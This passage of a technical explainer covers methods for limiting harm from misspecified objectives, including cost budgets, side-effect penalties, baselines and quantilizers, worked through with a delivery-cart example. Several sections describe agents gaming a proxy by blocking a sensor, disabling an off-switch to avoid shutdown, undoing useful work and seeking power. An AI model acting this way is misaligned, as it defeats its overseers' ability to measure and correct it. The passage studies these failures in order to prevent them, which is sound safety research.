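The algorithm raises μ when the policy exceeds its budget and lowers it, but never below zero, when the policy is under budget. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same technique to improve a second objective while keeping the loss on the first within bounds.

Suppose c is 1 for a broken vase, and a cap has already removed the gain from blocking the sensor. The shortcut scores 0.2 more than the detour, so any penalty above 0.2 makes the cart take the detour. With a budget of d = 0, the cart always takes the detour. With d = 0.1, the best policy randomly picks the shortcut one time in ten, for an average score of 0.52. The budget limits only the average harm, so it still permits a 10 percent chance of breaking the vase.

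A large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. If a customer pays an extra 1 for fast delivery, a penalty of 0.2 is no longer enough to protect the vase. Under a budget, the penalty weight μ instead rises until the expected harm is back within the limit d. But a budget limits only the harm it covers, so a budget for vases does not protect the carpet or the sensor.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a planner that minimizes side effects while giving up no more than a set amount of task reward, called the slack, δ. In the paper's example, a robot pushes a box across a rug and dirties it because its model doesn't include the rug. The robot learns a penalty for such damage from feedback, then looks for the plan with the lowest penalty among those within the slack. The designers don't have to express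 minutes of delay and the cost of cleaning a rug in the same unit. However, the method sets no limit on damage, so the robot will still dirty the rug if every clean route takes too long.

An algorithm finds the smallest slack that avoids all side effects by solving the task normally, then solving it again with every harmful action removed. The slack is the difference between the two expected rewards. If no solution remains, no amount of slack is enough. For the cart with a cap, the best score is 0.7 before the vase-breaking move is removed and 0.5 afterward, so the slack is 0.2. Without the cap, at H = 7, the best plan both times is to block the sensor, so the slack is zero and the cart tampers with the sensor without harming any vases. The method assumes that the task reward is correct except for leaving out side effects.

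To keep the total loss within δ, the planner considers only actions whose value is within (1−γ)·δ of the best one at each step. Losses of that size at every step add up to δ. This rule tightly limits the loss allowed in any single step. At γ = 0.95, allowing a one-step loss of 0.2 requires a δ of 4. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work which claims that designers can ignore the step limits and still get useful results, but that they lose the guarantee. If every step allows a loss of 0.2, five such losses could total 1.

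Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict this method to side effects that appear immediately after the action, are not catastrophic and don't prevent the agent from finishing the task. The first restriction suits a short horizon, since even a planner with H = 1 can predict an immediate effect. They also warn that the planner will use all its slack for even a small improvement. It might give up half of the task's expected reward to avoid every side effect, when giving up a quarter would have left a penalty of only 3.

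### Asking which side effects matter

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, address the difficulty of naming every harm in advance. They describe the world by features, such as the state of each door or carpet, and sort these into free to change, locked and unknown. The planner solves a linear program whose variables x(s,a) are the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. It sets x(s,a) to zero for every state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed, so the budget is zero for changes to any feature not known to be free.

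Such caution can leave the agent with a needlessly slow plan or none at all, so Zhang and colleagues let it ask the user questions. It asks only about features that a best plan would change under some possible set of answers. In their example, a robot has to reach a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and the others open a door, with or without moving one of two boxes. The robot might therefore ask about the carpet, that door and those two boxes, but not about a third box or another door, because no best plan changes them whatever the user says.

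If the agent can ask about only a few features, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most it could lose by not having asked something else. Suppose the cart knows that the detour is safe and scores 0.5, but not whether it may break the vase on the 0.7 route or dirty a doormat on a four-move route that scores 0.6. If it asks about the vase, the worst case is that the vase is off limits and the cart could have dirtied the doormat, a regret of 0.1. If it asks about the doormat, the worst case is that the doormat is off limits and the cart could have broken the vase, a regret of 0.2, so it should ask about the vase. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same authors, looks for the fewest questions needed to either find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

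Questions help only with features in the model. If the cart's model has no vase, the cart does not count the vase as an unknown feature, so it will neither protect the vase nor ask about it.

### Budgets that start afresh with every plan

A receding-horizon planner can keep every plan within its risk budget and still exceed the risk limit for the whole task. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, the planner looks 10 steps ahead, and the designers accept a 5 percent risk of collision over the whole task. Each plan covers a tenth of the task, so it is allowed a tenth of the risk, or 0.5 percent. All of that risk may fall in the plan's first step. The planner executes this step, discards the other nine, and makes a new plan with a new allowance of 0.5 percent. Over 100 steps, these risks can add up to 50 percent. According to *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021), the total risk in this scheme can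 exceed the intended limit by a factor equal to the planning horizon.

The designers could instead give each step a fixed share of 0.05 percent. That prevents overspending, but the planner can no longer save up for a step that needs more risk than the others. It is better to track the remaining budget. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), the remaining budget is part of the state, and the policy chooses both an action and the budget for the next step. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) permits an action only if its expected cost from then on fits the remaining budget, and proves that any policy that follows this rule satisfies the overall limit. The proof relies on a correct estimate of all future costs. A planner that looks only H steps ahead would need a terminal value for harm, meaning an estimate of the harm after those steps. If that estimate missed late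 costs, the planner could overspend again.

*Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) describes a planner that commits to a new plan only if that plan stays within the budget until it reaches a set of states where the budget renews. If the planner finds no such plan, it continues with the last one it committed to. If the first plan is valid, the planner never exceeds the budget.

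A budget for average harm can also make an agent reject its own plan when it replans. Suppose the cart may break 0.1 vases on average and will find a certain door open half the time. It plans to take a harmless route if the door is closed and a route with a 20 percent chance of breaking one vase if the door is open. This plan breaks 0.1 vases on average, so it is acceptable at the start. But if the cart finds the door open and replans with the same limit, the route is no longer acceptable, because its average harm is now 0.2 vases.

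*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) discusses a similar example by Haviv, who objected that a constrained plan can stop being optimal partway through. The paper argues that reaching a state mid-plan is a different problem from starting there, so the optimal plans can differ. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) shows that adding a state variable that tracks the constraint makes later plans agree with the original. In the example, this would allow the cart an expected 0.2 vases at the open door, because the closed-door case uses none of the budget.

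*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) is stricter because it applies the limit again in every situation the agent may find itself in. It would therefore forbid the risky route once the door is open. The choice between averaging harm and reapplying the limit depends on who bears the harm. Averaging makes sense for wear on a floor over a thousand trips, but it is harder to defend to the owner of the one vase behind the open door.

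### Penalizing change itself

Side-effect penalties don't require anyone to name the harm. They charge the planner for moving the world away from a baseline outcome, so that its reward becomes

r − w·d(s, s′)

where s is the state reached, s′ is the baseline outcome, d measures how far apart they are, and w is a weight that the designers choose. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the role of the weight with two examples. An agent can walk around a vase at little cost, so a moderate penalty is enough to save the vase. It cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, and there the task's large reward should outweigh the penalty.

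A simple choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline outcome. This gives the maximum charge for any irreversible change, so after breaking one vase the agent has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability* instead. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if the agent cannot get there, and smaller for longer journeys if the designers use a discount. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

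d(s, s′) = average over y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose a room has two positions for the cart and two vases, each whole or broken, which makes eight states. With both vases whole, the cart can reach all eight, since it can still break either vase. After breaking one vase it can reach four, and after breaking both, two. Without a discount, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both, so breaking the second vase adds 0.25.

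*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, measures what the agent could achieve instead of where it could go. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards that it never pursues. For each one, the agent estimates Q, the most it could earn from then on. The penalty for action a in state s is

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)| ÷ Σ Q_i(s, do nothing)

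The division makes the penalty independent of the size of the auxiliary rewards. Suppose the cart has three auxiliary rewards, each worth 10 if it does nothing, and one of them requires an intact vase. Breaking the vase reduces that reward to 0, so the penalty is 10/30, or one third. If we ignore the smaller changes that both routes make, any penalty weight above 0.6 makes the detour score higher than the shortcut. The penalty might also discourage blocking the sensor, since that changes the world too, but only if it lowers the score by over 0.8 more than the detour's penalty does.

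The auxiliary rewards need not include the true objective. Turner and colleagues expect the abilities needed for different goals to overlap, so that protecting some tends to protect the others. They see design as a repeated process in which people notice mistakes and correct the reward. The penalty is meant to prevent damage that would make those corrections useless.

They suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does useful work. If finishing the task ends the episode, the agent can receive no auxiliary reward afterward, and the penalty for finishing is 1 before weighting. If the task reward is also 1, an agent with a penalty weight above 1 will never finish.

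*Low impact agency* (2023), a review, groups relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) in one family of penalties that compare some kind of value between the actual state and the baseline outcome. Relative reachability, in its original form, penalizes only losses, whereas AUP also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues justify penalizing gains with the case of an agent that people are about to switch off. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve anything. Avoiding shutdown therefore counts as a gain in ability, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

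### Choosing the baseline outcome

The baseline outcome can be the world at the start, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, or the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

The *starting-state baseline* can make an agent block other people's changes. Krakovna and colleagues describe a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would make the starting state unreachable, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt. This baseline can also reward the agent for undoing its own work. If a robot gets a one-time reward for tidying a room but is penalized at every step for the difference from the original mess, it may do best to collect the reward and then restore the mess.

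The *inaction baseline* is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for that change. Now suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so keeping it whole counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. The agent can avoid further penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, a behavior known as offsetting. This baseline can also give the agent a reason to interfere with people. If it delivers a package and someone opens it, the opened package is a further deviation from the baseline.

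The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase. Afterward, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. People's responses to earlier actions are part of the new baseline, so they add no penalty.

| Baseline outcome | Reason to block other people's changes | Reason to undo useful work |
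|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes, if the changes are hard to reverse | Yes, if the task itself changes the starting state |
| Inaction | Only for changes that respond to the agent | Yes, if the task prevents something that would have happened |
| Stepwise inaction | No, if the changes would happen without its next action | No, because each change costs the agent only once |

The stepwise baseline also does not account for the agent's earlier mistakes. Suppose the cart has accidentally put a vase on the belt, where it will break if the cart now does nothing. Taking the vase off changes that outcome, so a penalty on gains as well as losses also penalizes the cart for saving the vase.

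*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* takes a related approach and rewards the agent for remaining able to do tasks that people might set later. On its own, this reward gives the agent an incentive to stop others from making those tasks harder. The paper therefore leaves out tasks that would be impossible after a default course of action, such as doing nothing, and shows that this removes the incentive in deterministic worlds.

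### What a short horizon does to a penalty

A one-step comparison can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the vase is still whole immediately after the action. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the stepwise baseline, so the agent receives no penalty.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent will be switched off unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. At γ = 0.996, this reward is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch at once and 249 if it does nothing for one step, because it could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, although the real difference between disabling the switch and accepting shutdown is 250.

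The solution is an *inaction rollout*, which simulates several more steps in which the agent does nothing, once after the action in question and once without it. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at one later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and give distant steps less weight. Rollouts apply the penalty for a delayed harm when the agent takes the action that causes it, so even a planner with H = 1 can account for it. The length of the rollout then matters more than H. But a rollout assumes that the agent does nothing further, so it misses harm that results from several of the agent's actions together.

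The horizon also changes the effect of a given penalty weight. Suppose a small change raises the proxy by 0.1 once and incurs a penalty of 0.05 at every step while it lasts, as it would under the starting-state and inaction baselines. With H = 1, the gain exceeds the penalty, so the planner makes the change and may make another at the next step. With H = 3, the penalty totals 0.15, so the planner does not make the change. Designers who shorten the horizon without raising the weight therefore weaken the penalty. The stepwise baseline penalizes the change by 0.05 only once, so the planner makes it at every horizon. If the planner can repeat the change indefinitely, it will, which allows the gradual depletion that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

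A short horizon can also suppress the bad incentives. If the vase takes three steps on the belt to break, and the penalty stops only when it breaks, a planner with H = 2 has no incentive to put it back. An agent with the starting-state baseline leaves the sushi alone while the customer is more than H steps away from eating it. It may still take the dish later, once the customer is within H steps of eating and the agent can reach the belt.

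### Objections to penalizing change

Doing nothing is not always a safe default. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road. If it stops steering, the car crashes. Spilling coffee in the car does no extra damage compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for it. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but acknowledge that it is hard to define one that works for every task.

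Saisubramanian and colleagues object that these penalties ignore human preferences and may discourage good side effects as well as bad ones. Turner and colleagues view design as a repeated process, which partly answers the objection. People can ask for a missed improvement in the next version of the reward, but they may be unable to repair broken equipment. This answer is weaker when delay is harmful, as when an agent fails to stop a leak that nobody told it about.

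In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue that an agent must explicitly consider its effects on others, and that preserving its own abilities is not enough. Suppose the cart leaves a heavy package in front of someone's door. The cart can move the package at any time, so without a discount it loses no reachability, but the person inside cannot get out. Their formulation generalizes the earlier methods to account for others, so designers have to decide whose interests to include and how to represent them.

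Side-effect penalties also differ in how much computation they need. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with 10,000 states requires 100 million comparisons. Krakovna and colleagues propose using a representative sample of states. AUP needs only one value function for each auxiliary reward, but a small set of auxiliary rewards may include none that depend on the vase.

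## What theory says about staying close to a reference policy

When no side-effect penalty covers the vase, ordinary behavior can still protect it without anyone naming it. If the couriers who used to deliver to the cart's room almost never broke the vase, a cart that moves much as they did will almost never break it either. Designers can therefore limit how far a planner departs from a reference policy, which is a trusted or at least familiar way of behaving. The amount of protection depends on how they measure the departure.

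### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, describes it as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximizes expected utility. A quantilizer chooses a plan as follows:

1. Take the probability D(a) with which the reference policy would choose each plan a.
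2. Rank the plans by their proxy scores.
3. Go down the ranking until the plans together hold a fraction q of the reference policy's probability.
4. Pick one of these plans at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

If the last plan on the list would take the total above q, only part of its probability counts. The fraction q is a share of probability, not of the number of plans, so a plan that the reference policy rarely chooses makes up little of the top tenth. At q = 1 the agent imitates the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the plans that the reference policy might choose.

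Suppose an older controller for the delivery cart takes the detour 60 percent of the time, idles 38 percent, takes the shortcut through the vase 1 percent, and happens to block the sensor 1 percent. The proxy ignores the vase, and the horizon is long enough for every route.

| q | Idle | Detour | Shortcut | Block sensor | Average proxy score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 60% | 1% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
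| 0.5 | 0 | 96% | 2% | 2% | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.30 | −0.70 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table. The true score rises at first, while selection mostly removes idling, then collapses as selection shifts to the two overrated plans.

The guarantee follows from one inequality. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer chooses plan a. A plan above the cutoff has Q(a) = D(a)/q, and a plan below it has Q(a) = 0. The plan at the cutoff gets whatever probability remains, which is at most D(a)/q. So for every plan,

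Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all plans:

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the reference policy's. The algorithm doesn't use c, so the inequality holds for any non-negative cost, whether it measures broken vases, dirty carpets or harms that nobody wrote down. The cost must be non-negative because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

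If the reference policy has a 0.001 probability of choosing a plan that causes a harm of 1,000, its expected harm is 1. A quantilizer's expected harm is then at most 10 with q = 0.1 and at most 100 with q = 0.01. A maximizer causes the full 1,000 if the harmful plan scores highest. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 may do the same, because the harmful plan can then fill the whole top fraction.

A quantilizer gets the highest proxy score possible under this guarantee. If an agent made some plan more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does, the bound would fail whenever that plan alone caused harm. The agent therefore maximizes its proxy score by raising the probability of each plan to the limit D(a)/q, starting with the highest-scoring plan, until it has used up all the probability, which is what the quantilizer's algorithm does.

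Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that some other mixtures of imitation and optimization lack this protection. For example, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of the proxy score and a bonus for resembling the demonstrations still settles on a single plan. When plans vary continuously, any single plan has zero probability under the reference policy, so no multiple of the reference policy's cost bounds the cost of always choosing that plan.

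Carey also turns the bound on cost into a bound on performance. If the proxy never underrates a plan, the quantilizer's average true score is at least its average proxy score minus k/q, where k is the average amount by which the proxy overrates the reference policy's plans. For the cart, the proxy overrates the shortcut and the blocked sensor by 2 each, and the older controller chooses them 2 percent of the time in total, so k = 0.04. At q = 0.1 the guaranteed minimum is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, as in the table. Designers who knew k could use this formula to choose q.

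### Selecting again at every step

The factor 1/q applies to each selection, so it can compound when an agent selects actions one at a time. If damage occurs only when the cart takes five particular actions in a row, and the reference policy takes each one 5 percent of the time regardless of what came before, the reference policy causes the damage about once in 3.2 million attempts. A quantilizer that picks a whole five-step plan at q = 0.1 causes it at most ten times as often. If the agent instead quantilizes each action separately, and the dangerous action ranks near the top every time, that action's probability rises from 5 to 50 percent at each step. All five then occur together once in 32 attempts, which is 10^5, or 100,000, times the reference rate.

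Selecting each action separately is less dangerous when each action's harm is independent of the others. If the cart makes five deliveries in five unconnected rooms, and the total harm is the sum of the harm in each room, then the harm in each room is at most ten times the reference level, and so is the total. Multi-step reward hacks by definition don't meet this condition, and for them even a mild preference can matter. An agent that doubles the chance of one action at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence about a million times as likely.

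A receding-horizon planner selects a new plan at every step. If it draws each plan from the top tenth, the bound of 10 applies to each plan but not to the sequence of first actions that the agent carries out. To keep the factor at 10 over a 200-step episode, the designers would have to set q to about 0.989 at each step. The planner could then discard only the worst 1.1 percent of its plans each time, which leaves little room to improve on the reference policy.

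A planner that executes more of each plan makes fewer selections. If it carries out all 20 steps of each plan, it makes only ten selections in 200 steps, but it cannot correct its course in between, and ten selections at q = 0.1 still allow a factor of ten billion. Carey instead ranks whole policies, so the agent selects once and still reacts to what it observes. This requires a proxy score for the entire episode, so the planner gives up its short horizon and any protection the horizon gave against distant hacks.

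Another approach limits how often the agent visits each state. Suppose it visits no state more than ten times as often as the reference policy does, counting with the same discount. If harm is the sum of non-negative amounts assigned to each visited state, it is then at most ten times the reference level. For a small, known world, this limit can be included in a linear program like the one Zhang, Durfee and Singh use for side effects. The limit avoids the multiplication but requires the agent to predict visits far beyond the next H steps.

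### Soft preferences and the chi-squared bound

MPPI has no cutoff at the top tenth, since every proposal keeps some weight. Bakshi and Bose prove a bound that covers any such reweighting. Let D be the reference distribution, which gives each of N proposals a weight of 1/N, and let P be the planner's own weights. The ratio w(a) = P(a)/D(a) is the factor by which the planner raises or lowers plan a. The chi-squared distance is the reference average of (w − 1)²:

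χ² = E_D[(w − 1)²]

Let e(a) be the proxy's error on plan a, meaning its proxy score minus its true score. The planner estimates its gain over the reference policy by comparing average proxy scores under P and D. The amount by which this estimate is too high is

E_P[e] − E_D[e] = E_D[(w − 1)·e] = E_D[(w − 1)·(e − ē)]

where ē is the average error under D. Subtracting ē changes nothing, because w − 1 averages to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the average squares, so

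error in the estimated gain ≤ σ · √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of e across the proposals. An error that all plans share does not count, since it has no spread. The same limit applies to an estimate that is too low.

If a planner gives four plans weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the reference policy weights them equally, the ratios w are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, so √χ² = 0.45. If the proxy's errors on these plans are 3, 1, −1 and −3, their spread is 2.24 and the bound on the weighted error is 1. The weighted error is also 1, because the errors grow in step with the extra weight. If the same errors fall in the order 1, −3, 3, −1, the spread and the bound are unchanged, but the weighted error is 0 and the estimated gain is exactly right. The bound describes the worst arrangement, and a planner that seeks high scores tends toward that arrangement because it gives more weight to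 overrated plans.

For a quantilizer, w is 1/q on a fraction q of the probability and 0 on the rest, so χ², the average of (w − 1)², is 1/q − 1. At q = 0.1, χ² = 9 and √χ² = 3. Choosing the single best of 256 proposals gives χ² = 255 and √χ² ≈ 16. With the same proxy, the best-of-256 planner can misestimate its own gain by more than five times as much as this quantilizer.

The estimated gain grows much more slowly as selection becomes stricter. If scores are normally distributed, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 256 averages a little under 3. The top-tenth planner is therefore guaranteed some true gain as long as the error spread is below about 58 percent of the score spread, while the best-of-256 planner needs it below about 18 percent. Bakshi and Bose prove that with normally distributed scores and a fixed error spread, the gain that best-of-N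 selection can guarantee falls without limit as N grows.

They also find the weights with the largest guaranteed gain, which is the estimated gain minus σ√χ². If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no reweighting can guarantee a gain, and the planner does best to keep the reference weights. Otherwise, the best weights are proportional to how far each plan's score exceeds a cutoff, and plans below the cutoff get zero weight. The temperature λ should then satisfy λ√χ² = σ, and calibrated MPPI uses this rule.

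MPPI executes the average of its plans, which can weaken the guarantee. If the true score is a smooth function of the plan, the guarantee can drop by an amount that grows with the spread of the weighted plans. If the true score is concave, meaning that the average of two plans always scores at least as high as the average of their scores, the guarantee is unchanged. The true score is not concave when the agent can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, because the average of those two plans can hit the obstacle.

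Replanning affects this bound differently from the quantilizer's. For deterministic dynamics, Bakshi and Bose write the difference between the planner's return and the reference policy's as a sum of contributions from each step of the episode. Part of each contribution is the true gain from reweighting the proposals, which is never negative if σ is correct and the weights are optimal for it. Small allowances at each step therefore add up instead of multiplying. But σ must be correct at every state the planner visits, including those the reference policy seldom reaches. The sum also includes a loss from random variation in the proposals and a "horizon gap" for consequences that arrive after the H predicted steps.

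### KL and chi-squared penalties

A more familiar measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the planner's average of log(P/D). Standard MPPI already uses it, since its exponential weights maximize the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from equal weights. Replacing that penalty with λχ²/2 produces the linear weights with a cutoff. In the earlier example of three plans that score 10, 9 and 5, this changes the weights at λ = 3 from 52, 38 and 10 percent to 56, 44 and 0 percent. At λ = 0.1, the chi-squared weights also put everything on the top plan, so neither penalty helps if it is too weak.

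χ² grows much more than KL when a planner makes a rare outcome likely. KL is the planner's average of the logarithm of P/D, whereas χ² is the planner's average of P/D, minus 1. If a planner raises an outcome's probability from one in a million to one in ten, the ratio is 100,000 but its logarithm is only 11.5. KL can then be as low as 1.06, while χ² is about 10,000.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps every ratio at or below 10, and has a χ² of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.3. The next table shows the worst-case expected harm under each of these limits, which depends on how rare the harm is.

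| Limit on the planner | Harm of 1,000 with reference probability 0.001 | Harm of 1,000,000 with reference probability 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Must equal the reference policy | 1 | 1 |
| No ratio above 10 | 10 | 10 |
| χ² at most 9 | 96 | about 3,000 |
| KL at most 2.3 | 432 | about 203,000 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only the limit on ratios protects equally in both columns. The chi-squared limit also protects in the second column, given that the spread σ of such a harm is about 1,000. A limit on KL allows the planner to cause a one-in-a-million disaster a fifth of the time.

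*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how reward error affects language models trained on human feedback with a KL penalty. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that errors become rare very quickly as they get larger, loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with no more true utility than the base model.

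This can happen even at a tiny KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy produces an outcome overrated by a million with probability 10^−18, and one overrated by a billion with probability 10^−27. Neither outcome has any true value. A policy that chooses the first outcome 0.1 percent of the time gains 1,000 in expected reward at a KL divergence of 0.03. One that chooses the second 0.01 percent of the time gains 100,000 at a KL divergence of 0.005. If the pattern continues, expected reward grows without limit while the divergence shrinks toward zero. By contrast, √χ² rises from a million for the first policy to about three billion for the second.

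Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models by searching for high-reward outputs, and found the results consistent with light-tailed error. They caution that heavy tails are common in real applications and may appear in future rewards. Bakshi and Bose note that certain light-tailed errors allow a bound proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so a KL penalty is not always a poor choice.

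*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), by Huang and colleagues, trains language models on preference data with a penalty that adds chi-squared distance to KL. Because KL is never negative, keeping the combined penalty small also keeps √χ² small. The guarantee is relative to policies within a limited chi-squared distance of the reference. Bakshi and Bose, who tighten one of the paper's bounds, credit it with showing that chi-squared penalties provide guarantees that KL penalties cannot. *Correlated Proxies* applies a chi-squared penalty to how often an agent visits each state. All these guarantees require the error to have a finite spread, so the chi-squared bound also guarantees nothing if the tail is heavy enough to make σ infinite.

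A planner that only chooses among plans sampled from the reference policy has some protection from the extreme cases. If it draws 256 plans, the chance that it picks a given harmful plan is at most 256 times that plan's probability under the reference policy, so a disaster with probability 10^−18 would practically never come up. Gradient training has no such limit, because it can raise the probability of outputs that the reference policy would practically never produce. The cross-entropy method falls between the two, because after several rounds of refitting it may propose plans that the reference policy almost never would.

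### Objections and replies

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where to find such a heap. The usual source is recorded human behavior, but the planner's reference is usually a program that imitates people. Suppose people break the vase once in 10,000 trips and the imitation breaks it once in 100. The guarantee limits the planner to 1/q times the imitation's rate, so q = 0.1 allows up to one broken vase in ten trips.

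*Embedded Agency* also asks how designers would estimate the reference policy's expected harm, or choose an acceptable level of risk. Once they have both numbers, they can easily calculate the lower limit on q. If the expected harm is 1 and the tolerance is 5, q must be at least 0.2. Estimating rare harms takes many trials: designers would need about 3,000 trips without an accident to say with 95 percent confidence that the accident rate is below one in a thousand. They do not need to foresee the kinds of harm to make this estimate, but they do need to recognize harm after it happens.

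*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that does not rely on human behavior. The agent moves at random until it has visited every state, then picks at random from the states whose observed reward reaches a threshold. Suppose that observed rewards are false in 1 percent of states and are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.9, a tenth of the states qualify, and at most a tenth of those have false rewards. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, whereas an agent that maximizes observed reward might choose a state whose true reward is 0. The first agent's loss approaches zero as the share of states with false rewards does. The method suits only worlds where the agent can visit every state once without doing lasting damage, such as breaking a vase.

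If a reference policy already contains rare harms, they limit how low q can be set. The older controller chose overrated plans 2 percent of the time, and at q = 0.02 the cart chose only those plans. Designers can remove the harms they can name, for instance with a cost budget, and use the quantilizer to limit the rest.

A quantilizer can also do worse than its reference policy by giving up large benefits that the proxy doesn't measure. Suppose half the plans under the reference policy have an unmeasured benefit of 1 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 1, so that they cancel on average. If the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only from that half and loses 1 every time. The inequality that limits harm still holds, since the average harm has only doubled from 0.5 to 1, but the benefits that offset it are gone. Carey's guarantee therefore subtracts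 a further c·(1 − q)/q, where c is the most that the proxy can underrate a plan. If the proxy can underrate plans by any amount but overrate them only to a limited degree, either pure imitation or pure optimization gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If errors have no limit in either direction, only imitation gives any guarantee. MIRI also lists ordinary actions with very high or very low utility as a weakness of quantilizing, so the method fits contained tasks better than decisions with far-reaching consequences.

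Staying close to a reference policy also limits performance, because the inequality Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q applies to excellent plans as well as terrible ones. If the older controller had found the detour once in a thousand trips, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would take it at most once in a hundred. A task that requires something no human has done, such as curing a disease, may need a plan that the reference policy would produce once in a billion attempts. Making that plan likely means accepting that any hidden harm could be multiplied by up to a billion. For tasks where a one-in-a-hundred effort is good enough, this factor is moderate. Taylor also suggests "targeted-impact" quantilization, which limits the agent's effects only within a chosen domain, so that it can have large effects elsewhere.

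*Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizing agent that improves itself, or builds another agent, has no special reason to make the result a quantilizer. An agent that accepts any good-enough outcome might reach one by building a maximizer. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if its reference policy would very rarely hand decisions to a maximizer, because the quantilizer will do so at most 1/q times as often as that policy. This argument is weaker when the reference policy comes from engineers, who start optimization programs every day.

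Quantilizers can also tend to keep their options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes how decision-makers, including quantilizers with a uniform reference policy, behave when the same utilities are rearranged among the outcomes. For example, with q = 0.5 and three outcomes, one in which the cart is off and two in which it stays on, such a quantilizer chooses the highest-ranked outcome two thirds of the time and the next one a third of the time. In four of the six possible rankings, the cart is more likely to stay on than to be off, because two of the three outcomes leave it on.

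A uniform reference policy already stays on two thirds of the time before any selection. If the designers instead use a reference policy that accepts shutdown in 999 cases out of 1,000, a planner that selects once at q = 0.1 resists at most 1 percent of the time. But a planner that makes the choice independently at each of 100 steps, with a 1 percent chance of resisting each time, would resist at least once in about 63 percent of episodes.

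## What theory says when the objective is learned

Instead of writing the proxy by hand, designers often train a reward model, or scorer, on human data, and the planner uses it to rank plans. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives a typical reason for this. Designers of a self-driving car know that it should sometimes cross a double line, but they struggle to define when. A scorer can learn such cases from examples, but it makes errors of its own. Caps, budgets and reference policies also depend on facts that the data may not supply, such as the value of an honest delivery or the rate of broken vases.

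### How a program infers a reward

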